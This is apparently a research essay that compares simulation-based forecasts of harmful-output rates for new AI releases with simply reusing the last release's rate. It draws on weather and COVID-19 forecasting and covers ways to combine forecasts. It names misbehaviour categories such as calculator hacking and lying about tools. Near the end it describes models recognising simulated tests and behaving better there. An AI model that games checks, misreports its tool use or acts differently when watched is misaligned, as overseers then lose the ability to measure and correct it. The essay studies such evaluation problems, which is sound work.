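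The results are slightly more encouraging when the simulated change is measured from a replay of the old model to a replay of the new one. Over three releases and nine categories, simulation beat persistence in nine of the twelve cases where the two replays differed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in nine of the other fifteen. All three losses among the twelve were for GPT-5.2. These samples are too small for the difference between 75 and 60 per cent to support a rule, but it would be reasonable to register the hypothesis, before the next release, that simulation beats persistence more often when the replays differ by at least that factor.

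### The 92 per cent figure

The most widely repeated result in simulation's favour is that it correctly predicted whether a rate would rise or fall 92 per cent of the time. That figure covers only the large changes, 13 of the 27 in the disallowed-content categories, and nobody could have known before the releases which changes would be large. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* lists the result among its key points without mentioning that it covers only large changes.

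Lerch and colleagues show with a simple experiment that selecting cases by their outcome can be badly misleading. Each outcome is the sum of a part that a good forecaster can know and a larger part that is luck. One forecaster knows the first part exactly and forecasts it. An "extremist" also knows it but always adds 2.5, a huge exaggeration given that the outcomes have a standard deviation of 1.

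| Forecaster | Mean squared error, all cases | Mean squared error, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Knows everything knowable | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Ignores it and forecasts the average | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but the best when only the highest outcomes count. Those outcomes are high partly through luck, which the honest forecaster rightly doesn't predict, so they average about 2.1 while the honest forecasts for them average only 0.7. Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma. If people judge forecasters only after disasters, always predicting disaster becomes a good strategy. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) adds that merely sorting forecasts into groups by outcome biases the evaluation.

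This affects both the 92 per cent and simulation's better win rate on large changes. Suppose a forecast missed every rate by a factor of 1.75. It would beat persistence wherever the rate changed by more than that factor and lose everywhere else, even though its accuracy never varied. The higher win rate on large changes is therefore better evidence of when persistence fails than of when simulation is reliable.

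The bias in the 92 per cent figure is milder than in the experiment. Tossing a coin to guess directions would be right about half the time whichever cases were chosen, so the figure is evidence of a real signal. But it overstates how often the signal will be right in use, because it includes only large changes, whose direction is easier to predict. Suppose simulation's log error follows a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, so that it is typically wrong by a factor of about 1.6. It will then get the direction right 58 per cent of the time when the real rate rises by a tenth, 79 per cent when it rises by half, and 99 per cent when it triples.

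Lerch and colleagues point out that selecting cases by the *forecast* avoids this problem, because the forecaster knows the forecast in advance. The fair version of the claim therefore uses the cases where simulation predicted a large change.

| Cases included | Direction right |
|---|---|
| Real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 | 12 of 13 (92%) |
| All cases | 20 of 27 (74%) |
| Simulated rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 | 10 of 12 (83%) |

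The 83 per cent figure is useful because a developer would want to know how far to believe a simulation that shows a large change. The result is good but fragile. Simulation predicted that sexual content would fall by a factor of 1.49 with GPT-5.2, but the rate rose. A slightly lower threshold would have included that case and lowered the result to 10 of 13, or 77 per cent.

Each simulated change in this table is the difference between two replays, so a steady bias in the pipeline cancels out. When changes are measured from the last real rate instead, simulation got the direction right in 14 of the 20 GPT-5.4 categories, and in five of the eight where it predicted a large change. In the other three (harassment, fabricated facts and calculator hacking), it predicted a large fall and the rate rose.

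Predicted increases were right more often than predicted decreases. Six of the twelve large changes between replays were increases, and the real rate rose all six times. The other six were decreases, and the real rate fell in only four. If this holds up, a developer should trust a simulated increase more than a simulated decrease. But all six increases came from two releases, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4.

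Directional accuracy also needs a baseline, and persistence can't be one because it never predicts a direction. One alternative that needs no simulation is to predict that each rate will reverse its last change. For GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which have the necessary history, this rule gets 11 of 18 directions right, against 13 for simulation. Among the eight large changes, both get seven right. The comparison is a little unfair to simulation, since it is easy to find a rule that works after seeing the data, and this one will do well whenever rates move at random around a stable level. Even so, a success rate of about 90 per cent on large changes is less impressive if a rule that ignores the new model can match it.

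There is still a strong case for caring most about large changes. A developer would not delay a release because a rate might rise from 5.0 to 5.5, but might do so if the rate could triple. Small changes are also a poor test of whether simulation predicts direction. The violence rate went from 11.3 with GPT-5.1 to 11.4 with GPT-5.2, and about 23 cases in each sample are too few to show whether the true rate rose or fell. Simulation predicted a fall, which was scored as an error in the count of 20 correct out of 27. So 74 per cent somewhat understates how well simulation predicts direction, just as 92 per cent overstates it.

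A developer can give large changes more weight without selecting them afterwards, either by setting a weight for each category in advance, based on how harmful it is, or by publishing a probability distribution for each rate instead of a single number. Lerch and colleagues describe scores for such distributions that emphasise the rates of greatest concern, such as those above some dangerous level, without rewarding exaggeration. In their experiment, the honest forecaster returned to first place under these scores and the extremist came last. The scores did not generally make it easier to detect which of two forecasts was better, so the ordinary logarithmic score remains a sensible main measure.

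### A convincing study

To settle whether simulation adds information, a study would repeat OpenAI's GPT-5.4 test over many releases, with a few changes. The developer would register both sets of forecasts before each release. OpenAI made its final GPT-5.4 forecasts blind, but after the release, so they did not show what it could have known when it decided to release the model. Software would copy the old rates directly from the counts, to prevent another error like the one in the rate for fabricated facts.

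Persistence should get the best data available, which means using the same graders as the simulation and the same recent weeks of traffic that its prefixes come from. Rare categories should get a longer window, chosen in advance. If OpenAI gives simulation fresher prefixes next time but still bases persistence on an average over the whole sampling period, simulation's relative score might improve only because its data is more recent.

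The developer would also replay the old model on the same conversations every time. This reveals the pipeline's current bias, measures the simulated change more cleanly and provides the control forecast that simulation has to beat. If the pipeline changes between releases, running both the old and new pipelines on one release would show whether old results still apply to the new pipeline.

The developer must name beforehand the one score that will decide the result. NLL is a good choice for accuracy, but it depends mostly on common kinds of misbehaviour, so the registration should also include a measure that treats categories equally. The weight from the encompassing regression would work, if the rule for handling extreme errors is fixed in advance. Otherwise the analyst can choose between weights of 0.32 and 0.84 after seeing the results.

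The number of releases matters more than the number of categories. If each release counts as one win or loss for simulation, it would need five wins out of five to reach the usual 5 per cent threshold. If its true win rate is three in four, a study would need about 23 releases to have an 80 per cent chance of showing that it beats a coin toss. Taking the size of each win into account would reduce that number, and so would pooling results from several developers, whose models and pipelines are less likely to share a fault.

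Outcomes should be public for every registered forecast, including those that turn out badly, with the underlying counts as well as the rates. The hardest cases are those where simulation changes what happens. If it predicts that the rate of hateful output will triple and the developer retrains the model, nobody can observe whether the original model's rate would have tripled after release. A study that scores only released models would leave out simulation's most useful warnings, as well as the false alarms that led to unnecessary retraining. The developer can't recover those outcomes, but it can publish the abandoned forecasts, run a new simulation for the retrained model and score that forecast separately.

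## Where has simulation come to beat persistence?

Simulation has overtaken persistence most clearly in weather forecasting, although the first computer forecasts did little better than assuming nothing would change. Results for epidemics are more mixed. In a large US comparison during the COVID-19 pandemic, two-thirds of the models forecast deaths better than a no-change rule, but they generally did badly when trends changed direction.

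### Measuring skill

Weather forecasters compare their forecasts with two naive ones. Persistence repeats the latest observed weather, and climatology gives the long-run average for the place and time of year. *Forecast verification*, an online guide by meteorologists, explains that a forecast may be accurate only because the weather was easy to predict. A forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season will nearly always be right, and so will both naive forecasts.

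Whether climatology or persistence is harder to beat depends on how far ahead the forecast looks. Suppose temperature varies around a fixed average with variance σ², and r is the correlation between today's temperature and the temperature on the forecast day. Climatology, which forecasts the average, has a mean squared error of σ². Persistence, which forecasts today's temperature, has a mean squared error of 2(1 − r)σ², so it is better only if r is above one half. That is usually true for tomorrow but not for a day two weeks away. Murphy (1992), in *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference*, also considers a mixture of the two. Giving today's temperature a weight of r and the average a weight of 1 − r reduces the error to (1 − r²)σ², which is never worse than either forecast alone.

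An AI developer could also use both the last release's rate and the average of earlier releases as references. The average of the three earlier GPT-5 models predicted GPT-5.4's hate rate better than the last release's rate did. For harassment, the average was slightly worse. It predicted 52.8 per 100,000 turns and the last release's rate predicted 56.0, while the actual rate was 63.4.

A skill score measures how far a forecast improves on the chosen reference:

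skill = (forecast's score − reference's score) / (perfect score − reference's score).

A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, and one that only matches the reference has a skill of 0. When the score is mean squared error, skill equals the out-of-sample R² that Welch and Goyal used for share returns, which is 1 minus the ratio of the forecast's error to the reference's.

The guide includes ten days of temperature forecasts for practice. From day 2 to day 10, their mean squared error is 7.1 (in squared degrees Celsius), while repeating the previous day's temperature gives 27.7. The skill against persistence is therefore 1 − 7.1/27.7, or 0.74. If the long-run average is 14 °C, forecasting that average every day (climatology) gives an error of 31.4, and the skill against it is 0.77.

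According to the guide, skill scores can be unstable in small samples, and OpenAI's results are an example. On the nine disallowed-content categories, simulation's skill against persistence, measured by squared log error, was 0.87 for GPT-5.1, −1.8 for GPT-5.2 and 0.36 for GPT-5.4.

### The first computer forecasts

In the spring of 1950, a small team spent 33 days and nights making weather forecasts on ENIAC, an early electronic computer. *Numerical Integration of the Barotropic Vorticity Equation* (Charney, Fjørtoft and von Neumann, 1950) describes four 24-hour forecasts. The team forecast the height at which air pressure falls to 500 millibars, roughly 5.5 km up, because the contours of that height show the large-scale winds.

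The simulation treated the atmosphere as a single layer. It assumed that air keeps its total spin, including the part from the Earth's rotation, as the wind carries it along. The computer worked out how this would change the height at each point on a grid, moved the map forward by one to three hours, and repeated this until it reached 24 hours. The grid points were 736 km apart, and a 24-hour forecast took about 24 hours to compute.

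Charney and his co-authors judged the results by eye. They called the forecast from 5 January 1949 "uniformly poor", but found good features in the one from 30 January and thought the next day's was even better. In *The ENIAC Forecasts*, Lynch (2008) re-created all four forecasts using a modern reconstruction of the 1949 weather and scored them against persistence. Lower is better for both scores in the table.

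| Forecast from | Root mean square error, simulation (m) | Root mean square error, persistence (m) | S1 score, simulation | S1 score, persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 January | 113 | 95 | 61 | 62 |
| 30 January | 99 | 115 | 46 | 63 |
| 31 January | 93 | 89 | 46 | 58 |
| 13 February | 82 | 81 | 39 | 50 |

Persistence had the lower root mean square error in three of the four cases, though two were close. Simulation had the better S1 score in all four, by a wide margin in three. The S1 score measures how well a forecast captures the differences between neighbouring points, which matter because they determine the wind.

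The scores disagree partly because the simulated heights had an average error of 31 to 56 metres across the whole map, and S1 is unaffected by an error that is the same everywhere. Subtracting each map's average error from both forecasts gives simulation the lower root mean square error in three of the four cases, although one is almost a tie. The team could not have made this correction in advance, because the average error had the opposite sign in one case.

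The original equation left out a minor effect that arises because the Earth's rotation acts differently at different latitudes. Lynch also found that including this effect reduced the root mean square error in all four cases, enough to beat persistence in three of them.

The forecasts' errors also gave Charney and colleagues clues about what to improve. The team followed 20 low-pressure troughs, and the simulation moved 16 of them too slowly and none too fast. They attributed the failed 5 January forecast mainly to the coarse grid, and some other errors to processes that a single-layer model leaves out.

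### How the lead grew

Weather services were using computer forecasts routinely within about five years. The early multi-layer models were more realistic but performed poorly, so forecasters went back to single-layer models, which remained useful for almost a decade.

According to *Weather and Climate Forecasting*, a history from the World Meteorological Organization, skilful forecasts ten days ahead were "little more than a dream" when the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) opened in the 1970s. The history reports that forecasts broke the "ten-day barrier" in February 2010.

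*Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts* (Haiden, Janousek and colleagues, 2025) compares ECMWF's six-day forecasts of the 500-millibar height with persistence. The forecasts' average error recently reached its lowest level on record in both hemispheres. In the northern hemisphere persistence had become less accurate, so the improvement did not come from weather that was easier to predict. In the southern hemisphere persistence had become slightly more accurate, so easier weather probably helped.

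A forecast's skill score can also rise because the reference forecast gets worse. ECMWF's winter temperature forecasts for three to four weeks ahead have recently started to beat persistence by a wide margin. Haiden and colleagues note that persistence did badly in those winters, apparently because there were no long spells of stationary weather. Simulation's skill of 0.87 for GPT-5.1 is likewise high in large part because the previous release's rate predicted GPT-5.1's rate poorly.

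In 2025 ECMWF began issuing forecasts from a machine-learning system that learned from past weather instead of simulating the atmosphere with the laws of physics. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* puts the new system's errors 5 to 15 per cent below those of the physical model for most variables in the medium range. The system needed decades of consistent records for training, and it still needs a detailed estimate of the current weather to start each forecast.

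### Rain in the next few hours

A forecaster can often predict rain in the next few hours better without simulating the atmosphere. Radar shows in fine detail where rain is falling. A simple program can measure how the rain moved between recent images and assume it will keep moving at the same speed and direction. This is a form of persistence in which the rain stays the same but its position changes.

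A full simulation must estimate temperature, humidity and wind throughout the atmosphere from incomplete observations, so it may start with a shower in the wrong place. It also takes time to run, and the observations are out of date by the time it finishes. Suppose a shower 10 km wide is moving at 40 km an hour towards a town 20 km away. Extrapolating the shower's movement from radar predicts rain in the town in about half an hour. A simulation that starts with the shower 15 km to one side predicts no rain there, even if its physics is perfect.

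Extrapolation gets worse as showers grow, die out and form elsewhere. Simulation can predict some of these changes, so it eventually forecasts better than extrapolation, often after about six hours.

Weather forecasters can choose between persistence and simulation based on whether they are forecasting one hour ahead or twelve. Developers can't choose between the last release's rate and simulation in a similar way, because nobody knows before release how far the new model's behaviour has moved from the old one's.

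### COVID-19 deaths

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst set up the COVID-19 Forecast Hub in April 2020 to collect forecasts from many teams. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) scored 28 models' forecasts of weekly deaths one to four weeks ahead, over 79 weeks.

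Teams had to give ranges of likely values as well as a central forecast. The score adds the width of each range to a penalty for missing it. If a team's 50 per cent range is 40 to 60 deaths and the outcome is 30, the range is 20 wide and misses by 10. The penalty is four times the miss, so the total is 20 + 40 = 60. The full score combines many such ranges, and lower is better.

The naive baseline therefore needed ranges too. Its central forecast was the number of deaths reported in the latest week, and its ranges came from the size of past week-to-week changes. A developer could likewise use past changes between releases to give persistence forecasts a range of plausible rates instead of a single number.

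Eighteen of the 27 other models beat the baseline. The two best single models had over a third less error than the baseline, and the worst had more than three times as much. Some of the top models simulated how the disease spreads and others mostly extrapolated from the data, so a model could do well without simulating the spread. Extra data, such as how much people were travelling, did not guarantee accuracy.

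The Hub also combined the teams' forecasts, first by averaging them and later by taking the median. The combined forecast had 39 per cent less error than the baseline, the best result of all, and was the only one to beat the baseline in every location. It was rarely the best forecast for a particular place and week, but it ranked in the top half more than three-quarters of the time.

As with weather, persistence was harder to beat at short range. Eleven models had a lower average error than the persistence baseline one week ahead, and 19 did four weeks ahead, because the baseline's error had nearly doubled.

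The models did worst when trends changed quickly. Their forecasts were generally too low while deaths were rising and too high while deaths were falling. During waves in North Dakota and Florida, the combined forecast's 95 per cent ranges contained the outcome less than 80 per cent of the time. Persistence makes the same mistake in every wave, so a model could beat it on average without being able to predict a turning point. Cramer and colleagues caution against judging models only on turning points, because of the forecaster's dilemma described earlier.

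Deaths were also easier to forecast than infections, because they come later and nearly all the models could use reported cases as an early sign. Forecasts of cases and hospital admissions were less dependable. *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset* records that in September 2021 the Hub dropped case forecasts more than a week ahead, and hospital forecasts more than 14 days ahead, from its main combined forecast.

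### How AI releases compare

Weather simulation uses physical laws that do not change. Epidemic modellers know how infection spreads, but people change their behaviour as deaths rise, sometimes because of the forecasts. Only 7 of the 28 COVID-19 models included an explicit assumption that behaviour would change during the forecast period.

By contrast, deployment simulation runs the actual model and has to approximate only its surroundings, such as tools and users. It might therefore do best where a reply depends on text alone, though the results for GPT-5.4 suggest one badly simulated tool more than a general weakness outside plain text. Simulation's skill against persistence was 0.36 on the nine disallowed-content categories and −0.66 on the other eleven, which include those involving tools. Calculator hacking accounts for all of that gap, since skill on the remaining ten categories would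 have been 0.46 without it.

Accurate starting data matters most at short range. In November 2024, ECMWF upgraded its system to make fuller use of temperature readings from weather stations, among other changes. The score for northern winter temperatures improved by 11 per cent one day ahead but by only 2 per cent ten days ahead. A simulated chat reply is a very short-range forecast. It starts from a real conversation and adds one reply, so small errors have little time to grow. But in a coding task with hundreds of tool calls, one unrealistic tool result early on can change everything that follows.

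Persistence also needs good data. The COVID-19 baseline tended to make large errors when a state had just added a backlog of old deaths to one week's count, while the other models generally avoided them. OpenAI's mistaken entry for fabricated facts distorted the persistence forecast in the same way.

Disease and weather forecasting differ most from forecasting AI releases in how often forecasters learn whether they were right. The Hub's evaluation covered 556,050 predictions. Many were closely related, but they spanned several waves of the disease. Before its 2024 upgrade, ECMWF compared the old and new systems on more than 1,000 forecast runs. OpenAI has published scored simulation forecasts for three releases, and only one set was preregistered.

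A developer can test its simulator between releases, since it can't release models more often just to collect scores. Replaying the current model on its own traffic every week would give about fifty checks a year and could expose a faulty browser tool long before the next release, but it would not show how well the simulation predicts a new model. To test that, the developer could run each new pipeline on old releases, provided it has kept the models and the conversations. This would borrow another practice from ECMWF, which runs its current system on past dates to see how well it would have done.

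Even then, experience would accumulate more slowly than it did in weather forecasting. The atmosphere follows the same physical laws every year, so a correction to a forecasting model's physics stays useful. A new AI model may use different tools or work on longer tasks, and a simulation pipeline that has become accurate for one model may have faults that show up only with the next.

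## Should the two forecasts be combined?

Averaging the last release's rate with the simulated one would have avoided the worst errors of either forecast. But over the three releases with published rates, no way of combining the two has clearly beaten simulation alone.

### The best weight

In 1969 Bates and Granger showed how to weight two forecasts so that their combined expected squared error is as small as possible. As before, let the logarithm of the new model's rate differ from the old one's by a change d with variance τ², and let the simulation miss the new rate by an error e with variance σ². Suppose that d and e both average zero and are unrelated. If the simulation gets a weight of w and the old rate gets 1 − w, the combined forecast misses by

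we − (1 − w)d,

and its expected squared error is

w²σ² + (1 − w)²τ².

A larger w lets in more of the simulation's error and less of the old rate's. The total is smallest where its derivative, 2wσ² − 2(1 − w)τ², equals zero, which gives

w = τ² / (τ² + σ²).

Suppose rates typically change by a factor of 1.8 between releases (τ = 0.6) and the simulation is typically wrong by a factor of 1.5 (σ = 0.4). The simulation then gets a weight of 0.36/0.52, or 0.69. For hate, where the old rate was 17.9 per 100,000 turns and the simulated rate was 25.1, the combined forecast would be 22.6. It would typically be wrong by a factor of 1.4, less than either forecast alone.

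Even a poor simulation should get some weight. If rates typically change by τ = 0.3 between releases and the simulation's error is twice that, the simulation gets a weight of 0.2, and including it cuts the expected squared error by a fifth.

The same idea works for more than two forecasts. *Bates/Granger (1969) Forecast Combination Approach*, the documentation for some forecasting software, describes a method that weights each forecast in inverse proportion to its mean squared error. A developer could use this method to add the average of several past models as a third forecast.

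### Both forecasts tend to miss in the same direction

For GPT-5.4, the mean squared log error was 0.58 for persistence and 0.75 for simulation. The formula gives simulation a weight of a little over 0.4 and predicts a combined error of about 0.33. The actual error with that weight would have been 0.53, only slightly lower than for persistence alone.

Combining the two forecasts does not bring the expected benefit because their errors were correlated, at about 0.6. In 16 of the 20 categories, both forecasts were too low or both were too high. For emotional reliance, the forecasts were 12.6 and 10.6 and the real rate was 32.1, so no average of the two comes near it.

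Averaging helps most when the outcome falls between the two forecasts, as it did for claimed real-world experiences. Persistence predicted 49.0, simulation predicted 15.4, and the real rate was 34.5. Averaging the logarithms of the two forecasts with equal weight gives 27.5, which is closer to the real rate than either forecast.

Both forecasts miss changes in traffic, so some shared error is unavoidable. The formula can allow for correlated errors, but the developer then has to estimate the correlation too.

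### Why equal weights are hard to beat

Forecasters have repeatedly found that a plain average does as well as or better than carefully estimated weights. *Bias–Variance Trade-Off and Shrinkage of Weights in Forecast Combination* calls equal weights the most successful and common approach, even though they ignore all data on past performance. Equal weights may be wrong, but they contain no estimation error. If conditions stay the same, estimated weights are right on average, but any particular estimate may be far off.

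If w* is the best weight, using w instead increases the mean squared error by (w − w*)² times the average squared gap between the two forecasts. An estimated weight is therefore better than an equal one only if its typical error is smaller than the distance between w* and one half. The regression on the twenty GPT-5.4 categories gave a weight with a standard error of 0.39, so estimating the weight is better only if the best weight is below 0.11 or above 0.89.

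The table shows the mean squared log error for GPT-5.4 under different weightings of the two forecasts, including the two that the regression produced, one with calculator hacking and one without it.

| Weight on simulation | All 20 categories | Without calculator hacking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (persistence) | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.30 |
| 1 (simulation) | 0.75 | 0.31 |

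Equal weights are slightly worse than the best choice in each column. The estimated weights do well only on the data used to estimate them.

A harder test is to estimate the weight on one release and use it for the next. On the nine disallowed-content categories, the weight on simulation estimated from GPT-5.1 is 1.2. Using it for GPT-5.2 would have produced an error of 0.91, or 0.69 if the developer had capped the weight at one, compared with 0.33 for equal weights. The weight estimated from GPT-5.2 is only 0.1. Using it for GPT-5.4 would have produced an error of 0.42, compared with 0.34 for equal weights. Both times, the developer would have favoured the forecast that had done well on the previous release, but the other forecast did better on the next one.

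Pooling the data from GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 gives a weight of 0.78 and an error of 0.30 for GPT-5.4, slightly lower than the error with equal weights. Estimated weights may therefore become useful as releases accumulate. Until then, a developer who wants a weighted average should start with equal weights and adjust them only slowly.

### Correcting the old rate with a ratio

A weighted average treats the simulation as a second opinion on the level of the new rate. The developer could instead use simulation only to estimate the change, and take the level from real use:

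forecast = old real rate × (new model's simulated rate / old model's simulated rate).

If the pipeline finds only 60 per cent of the real cases for both models, the 60 per cent appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. The correction resembles the intercept correction described earlier, but it measures the simulator's bias with the current pipeline and traffic rather than using the error in the last release's forecast.

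OpenAI already uses part of this method. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it predicted changes by comparing simulations of the new and old models. But it took its forecast rates, such as 8.6 harassing replies per 100,000 turns, directly from simulation without rescaling them to match real use.

Williams and colleagues published rates that allow a test on nine GPT-5.4 categories. They do not label the old model's simulated rate, but it almost certainly comes from same-model resampling, in which GPT-5.2 answers its own traffic. The team lists such a run, and the simulated rate for hate is 14.3, whereas the forecast for GPT-5.2 from GPT-5.1's traffic was 27.6. All rates in the table are per 100,000 turns.

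| Category | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.2, replayed | GPT-5.4, simulated | Ratio forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremism | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Hate | 17.8 | 14.3 | 25.1 | 31.2 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 7.2 | 7.3 | 7.9 | 7.8 | 12.3 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 24.9 | 26.2 | 15.9 | 15.1 | 15.9 |
| Self-harm | 5.0 | 6.2 | 5.5 | 4.4 | 3.7 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 100.3 | 92.1 | 81.4 | 110.2 |
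| Violence | 11.4 | 9.5 | 11.5 | 13.8 | 13.7 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 13.2 | 19.7 | 12.0 | 8.0 | 11.4 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 37.6 | 36.5 | 54.4 | 63.4 |

The geometric mean factor error is 1.39 for the ratio forecast, 1.48 for plain simulation and 1.65 for persistence. These figures are an after-the-fact calculation on nine categories, using a method that nobody preregistered. The ratio forecast was closer than plain simulation in four categories and further off in four, and the two tied on extremism. Most of the ratio forecast's lead comes from harassment; without that category, its error is 1.42, against 1.45 for plain simulation.

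Harassment shows the correction working as intended. The replay found 37.6 cases where real use had produced 56.0, so it was too low by a factor of 1.49. The simulation of GPT-5.4 was too low by a similar proportion, and the correction reduced its factor error from 1.74 to 1.17. (Persistence did slightly better still, at 1.13, because the rate had barely changed.)

For non-violent wrongdoing, the replay was also wrong by a factor of 1.49, this time too high. But the simulation of GPT-5.4 did not have that bias. It forecast 12.0, close to the actual 11.4, and the correction lowered the forecast to 8.0.

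Counting noise may explain the difference. The correction adds noise from two more counts, the old model's real cases and its replayed ones. If the replay covered about 200,000 turns, harassment had about 112 real cases and 75 replayed ones, and chance alone would typically separate the two rates by a factor of 1.16. Non-violent wrongdoing had about 26 real cases and 39 replayed ones, for a typical gap of 1.29. A gap of 1.49 is good evidence of a lasting bias for harassment, but could be chance for non-violent wrongdoing. A cautious developer would have corrected only gaps too large for chance to explain. Of the nine, only harassment clearly has such a gap, and correcting it alone gives a mean factor error of 1.41.

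### When the bias does not cancel

The ratio removes only a bias that multiplies both simulated rates by the same factor. Suppose the real rates are 10 per 100,000 for the old model and 20 for the new one, and a fault in the simulation adds 10 false cases per 100,000 to each. The simulated rates are then 20 and 30, so the ratio is 1.5 and the forecast for the new model is 15 instead of 20. OpenAI suspected roughly this kind of fault in its GPT-5.5 results for fabricated facts, and thought it might affect the old and new models differently, which would distort the ratio further.

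The new model may also recognise simulations more often than the old one. Suppose both models would misbehave in 100 of 100,000 real tasks, but when those tasks are simulated, the new model recognises 30 of the 100 as simulations and behaves well in them. The simulated rates are then 100 and 70 per 100,000, and their ratio predicts a 30 per cent improvement even though the real rate is unchanged. OpenAI names such evaluation awareness as a limitation of its alignment results for GPT-6 Astra.

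According to a reply under the forum post by Williams and colleagues, models tend to mention evaluations when a tool returns an error or something unexpected happens, such as a file having changed since the model last looked at it. This occurs in both real and simulated use. But a new model that issues unfamiliar commands could get odd results from a tool simulator more often than the old model does, and so mention evaluations more often.

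Replaying the old model is also easier for the pipeline than simulating a new one, so the new model's simulation may contain errors that the replay does not reveal.

The worst GPT-5.4 forecast was for calculator hacking, which the published table omits, so nobody outside OpenAI can check whether the ratio would have fixed it. If the pipeline had also missed seven in eight of GPT-5.2's cases, the replay would have produced a rate of about 1.4 per 100,000 turns instead of the real 11.0. The ratio forecast for GPT-5.4 would then have been about 13.6, wrong by a factor of 2.6 instead of 21. If the replay had matched the real rate, the ratio would have left the forecast unchanged.

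### Keeping the old rate unless the simulated change is large

A developer could also use the old model's real rate by default and switch to the simulation only when the simulated change is larger than the simulation's usual error. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, which is a natural threshold. The forecast would then be the old model's real rate if the two models' simulated rates differ by less than a factor of 1.5, and the new model's simulated rate otherwise.

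The rule is simple enough to register before a release, and it stops staff from reacting to every small difference. But the threshold has to reflect the simulator's total error. The statistical test OpenAI used for GPT-5.6 Sol accounts only for counting noise, so even a tiny difference will pass it if the simulation is large enough. The error from replaying the old model is also too low a threshold, because it leaves out errors that arise only with a new model.

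This table compares the methods by geometric mean factor error on the nine disallowed-content categories at each release. The "equal weights" method averages the logarithms of the old real rate and the new simulated rate.

| Method | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | All 27 forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 2.37 | 1.49 | 1.65 | 1.80 |
| Simulation | 1.43 | 2.11 | 1.48 | 1.64 |
| Equal weights | 1.75 | 1.71 | 1.56 | 1.67 |
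| Ratio correction | 1.75 | 1.86 | 1.39 | 1.66 |
| Threshold of 1.5 | 1.48 | 2.11 | 1.41 | 1.64 |

Every method that uses simulation has an overall error between 1.64 and 1.67, so the ratio correction's lead on GPT-5.4 does not hold across releases. The methods differ more in how much their error varies from release to release. Equal weighting was not the best method for any release, but its error stayed between 1.56 and 1.75, while simulation's ranged from 1.43 to 2.11. A developer who mainly wants to avoid a very bad set of forecasts has some reason to prefer equal weighting.

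The threshold rule did not protect against simulation's bad results for GPT-5.2, because the changes that passed the threshold were the false ones. A simulated change can be large because the model changed or because the simulator failed, and the rule accepts both. The problem is worse when the rule is applied to all twenty GPT-5.4 categories. Most of them have no GPT-5.2 replays, so the simulated change has to be measured from the old real rate. The rule then replaces the old rate of 11.0 for calculator hacking with 1.7, and its mean squared log error is 0.82, higher than that of either persistence or simulation.

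The rule also discards real but moderate changes. Simulated harassment rose by a factor of 1.40 between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, just short of the threshold, so the forecast would have stayed at 32.0 per 100,000 turns, but the real rate rose to 70.4. If a rate rose by 40 per cent with each of four releases and the simulation measured every increase correctly, the rule would never forecast an increase, though the rate would have nearly quadrupled.

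Near the threshold, a small difference in the simulated rate can change the forecast a lot. If the old rate is 20 in both real use and replay, raising the simulated rate from 29 to 31 raises the forecast from 20 to 31. A weighted average avoids this jump because it changes gradually with the simulated rate.

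## When should the last rate be the default for a release decision?

A developer can be right to act on a simulated rise in harmful replies even if the last release's rate is the better forecast on average. Factor error penalises overestimates and underestimates equally, but a developer usually loses more by missing a rise than by preparing for one that never comes.

### When a missed harm costs ten times as much

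Suppose a developer can add a safeguard to any category before release, such as a filter that blocks some replies. An unnecessary safeguard costs 1 unit, because it delays the release and blocks harmless replies. Leaving out the safeguard costs 10 units if the rate then at least doubles. If p is the chance of a doubling, leaving it out has an expected cost of 10p, and adding it has an expected cost of 1 − p. The developer should add it when

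10p > 1 − p,

which means when p is above 1/11, or about 9 per cent. At these costs, a warning is worth acting on even if it is probably false.

The 27 disallowed-content comparisons that Williams and colleagues published show how this could work. In six of them, the rate in the new model's simulation was at least 1.5 times the rate in the old model's replay. The real rate at least doubled in five of those six and in one of the other 21. The table applies the invented costs to three policies.

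| Policy | Unnecessary safeguards | Missed doublings | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never add one (persistence taken at face value) | 0 | 6 | 60 |
| Add one to every category | 21 | 0 | 21 |
| Add one where the simulated rate rises by a factor of at least 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 11 |

The warning about hate was one of the five correct ones. The simulated rate of 25.1 per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.4 was well below the real rate of 39.0, but it was far enough above the 14.3 from GPT-5.2's replay for the developer to add a safeguard.

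This calculation uses outcomes that nobody knew at the time, and two of the five correct warnings were for extremism, where the counts are tiny. Without extremism, the totals are 40, 20 and 11, in the same order as before. Simulation did worse on the other eleven GPT-5.4 categories. The rates of calculator hacking, emotional reliance and lying about tools all more than doubled, but simulation showed a large rise over the old rate only for lying about tools. Across these eleven categories, acting on simulation would have totalled 20 units, compared with 30 for never acting and 8 for adding a safeguard to all of them. A simulated rise is therefore a good reason to act, but simulation misses too many real rises to justify doing nothing when it shows none.

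A developer could also make persistence more cautious by adding a margin to the old rate. Suppose rates typically change by a factor of 1.8, and underestimating a rate is ten times as bad as overestimating it by the same amount. The developer should then prepare for about 2.2 times the old rate, which the real rate has a 1 in 11 chance of exceeding. For hate, that would have been 40 per 100,000, almost exactly the real rate. But every category would get the same margin, so the margin wouldn't help a developer with limited staff decide where to look first.

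### The burden of proof

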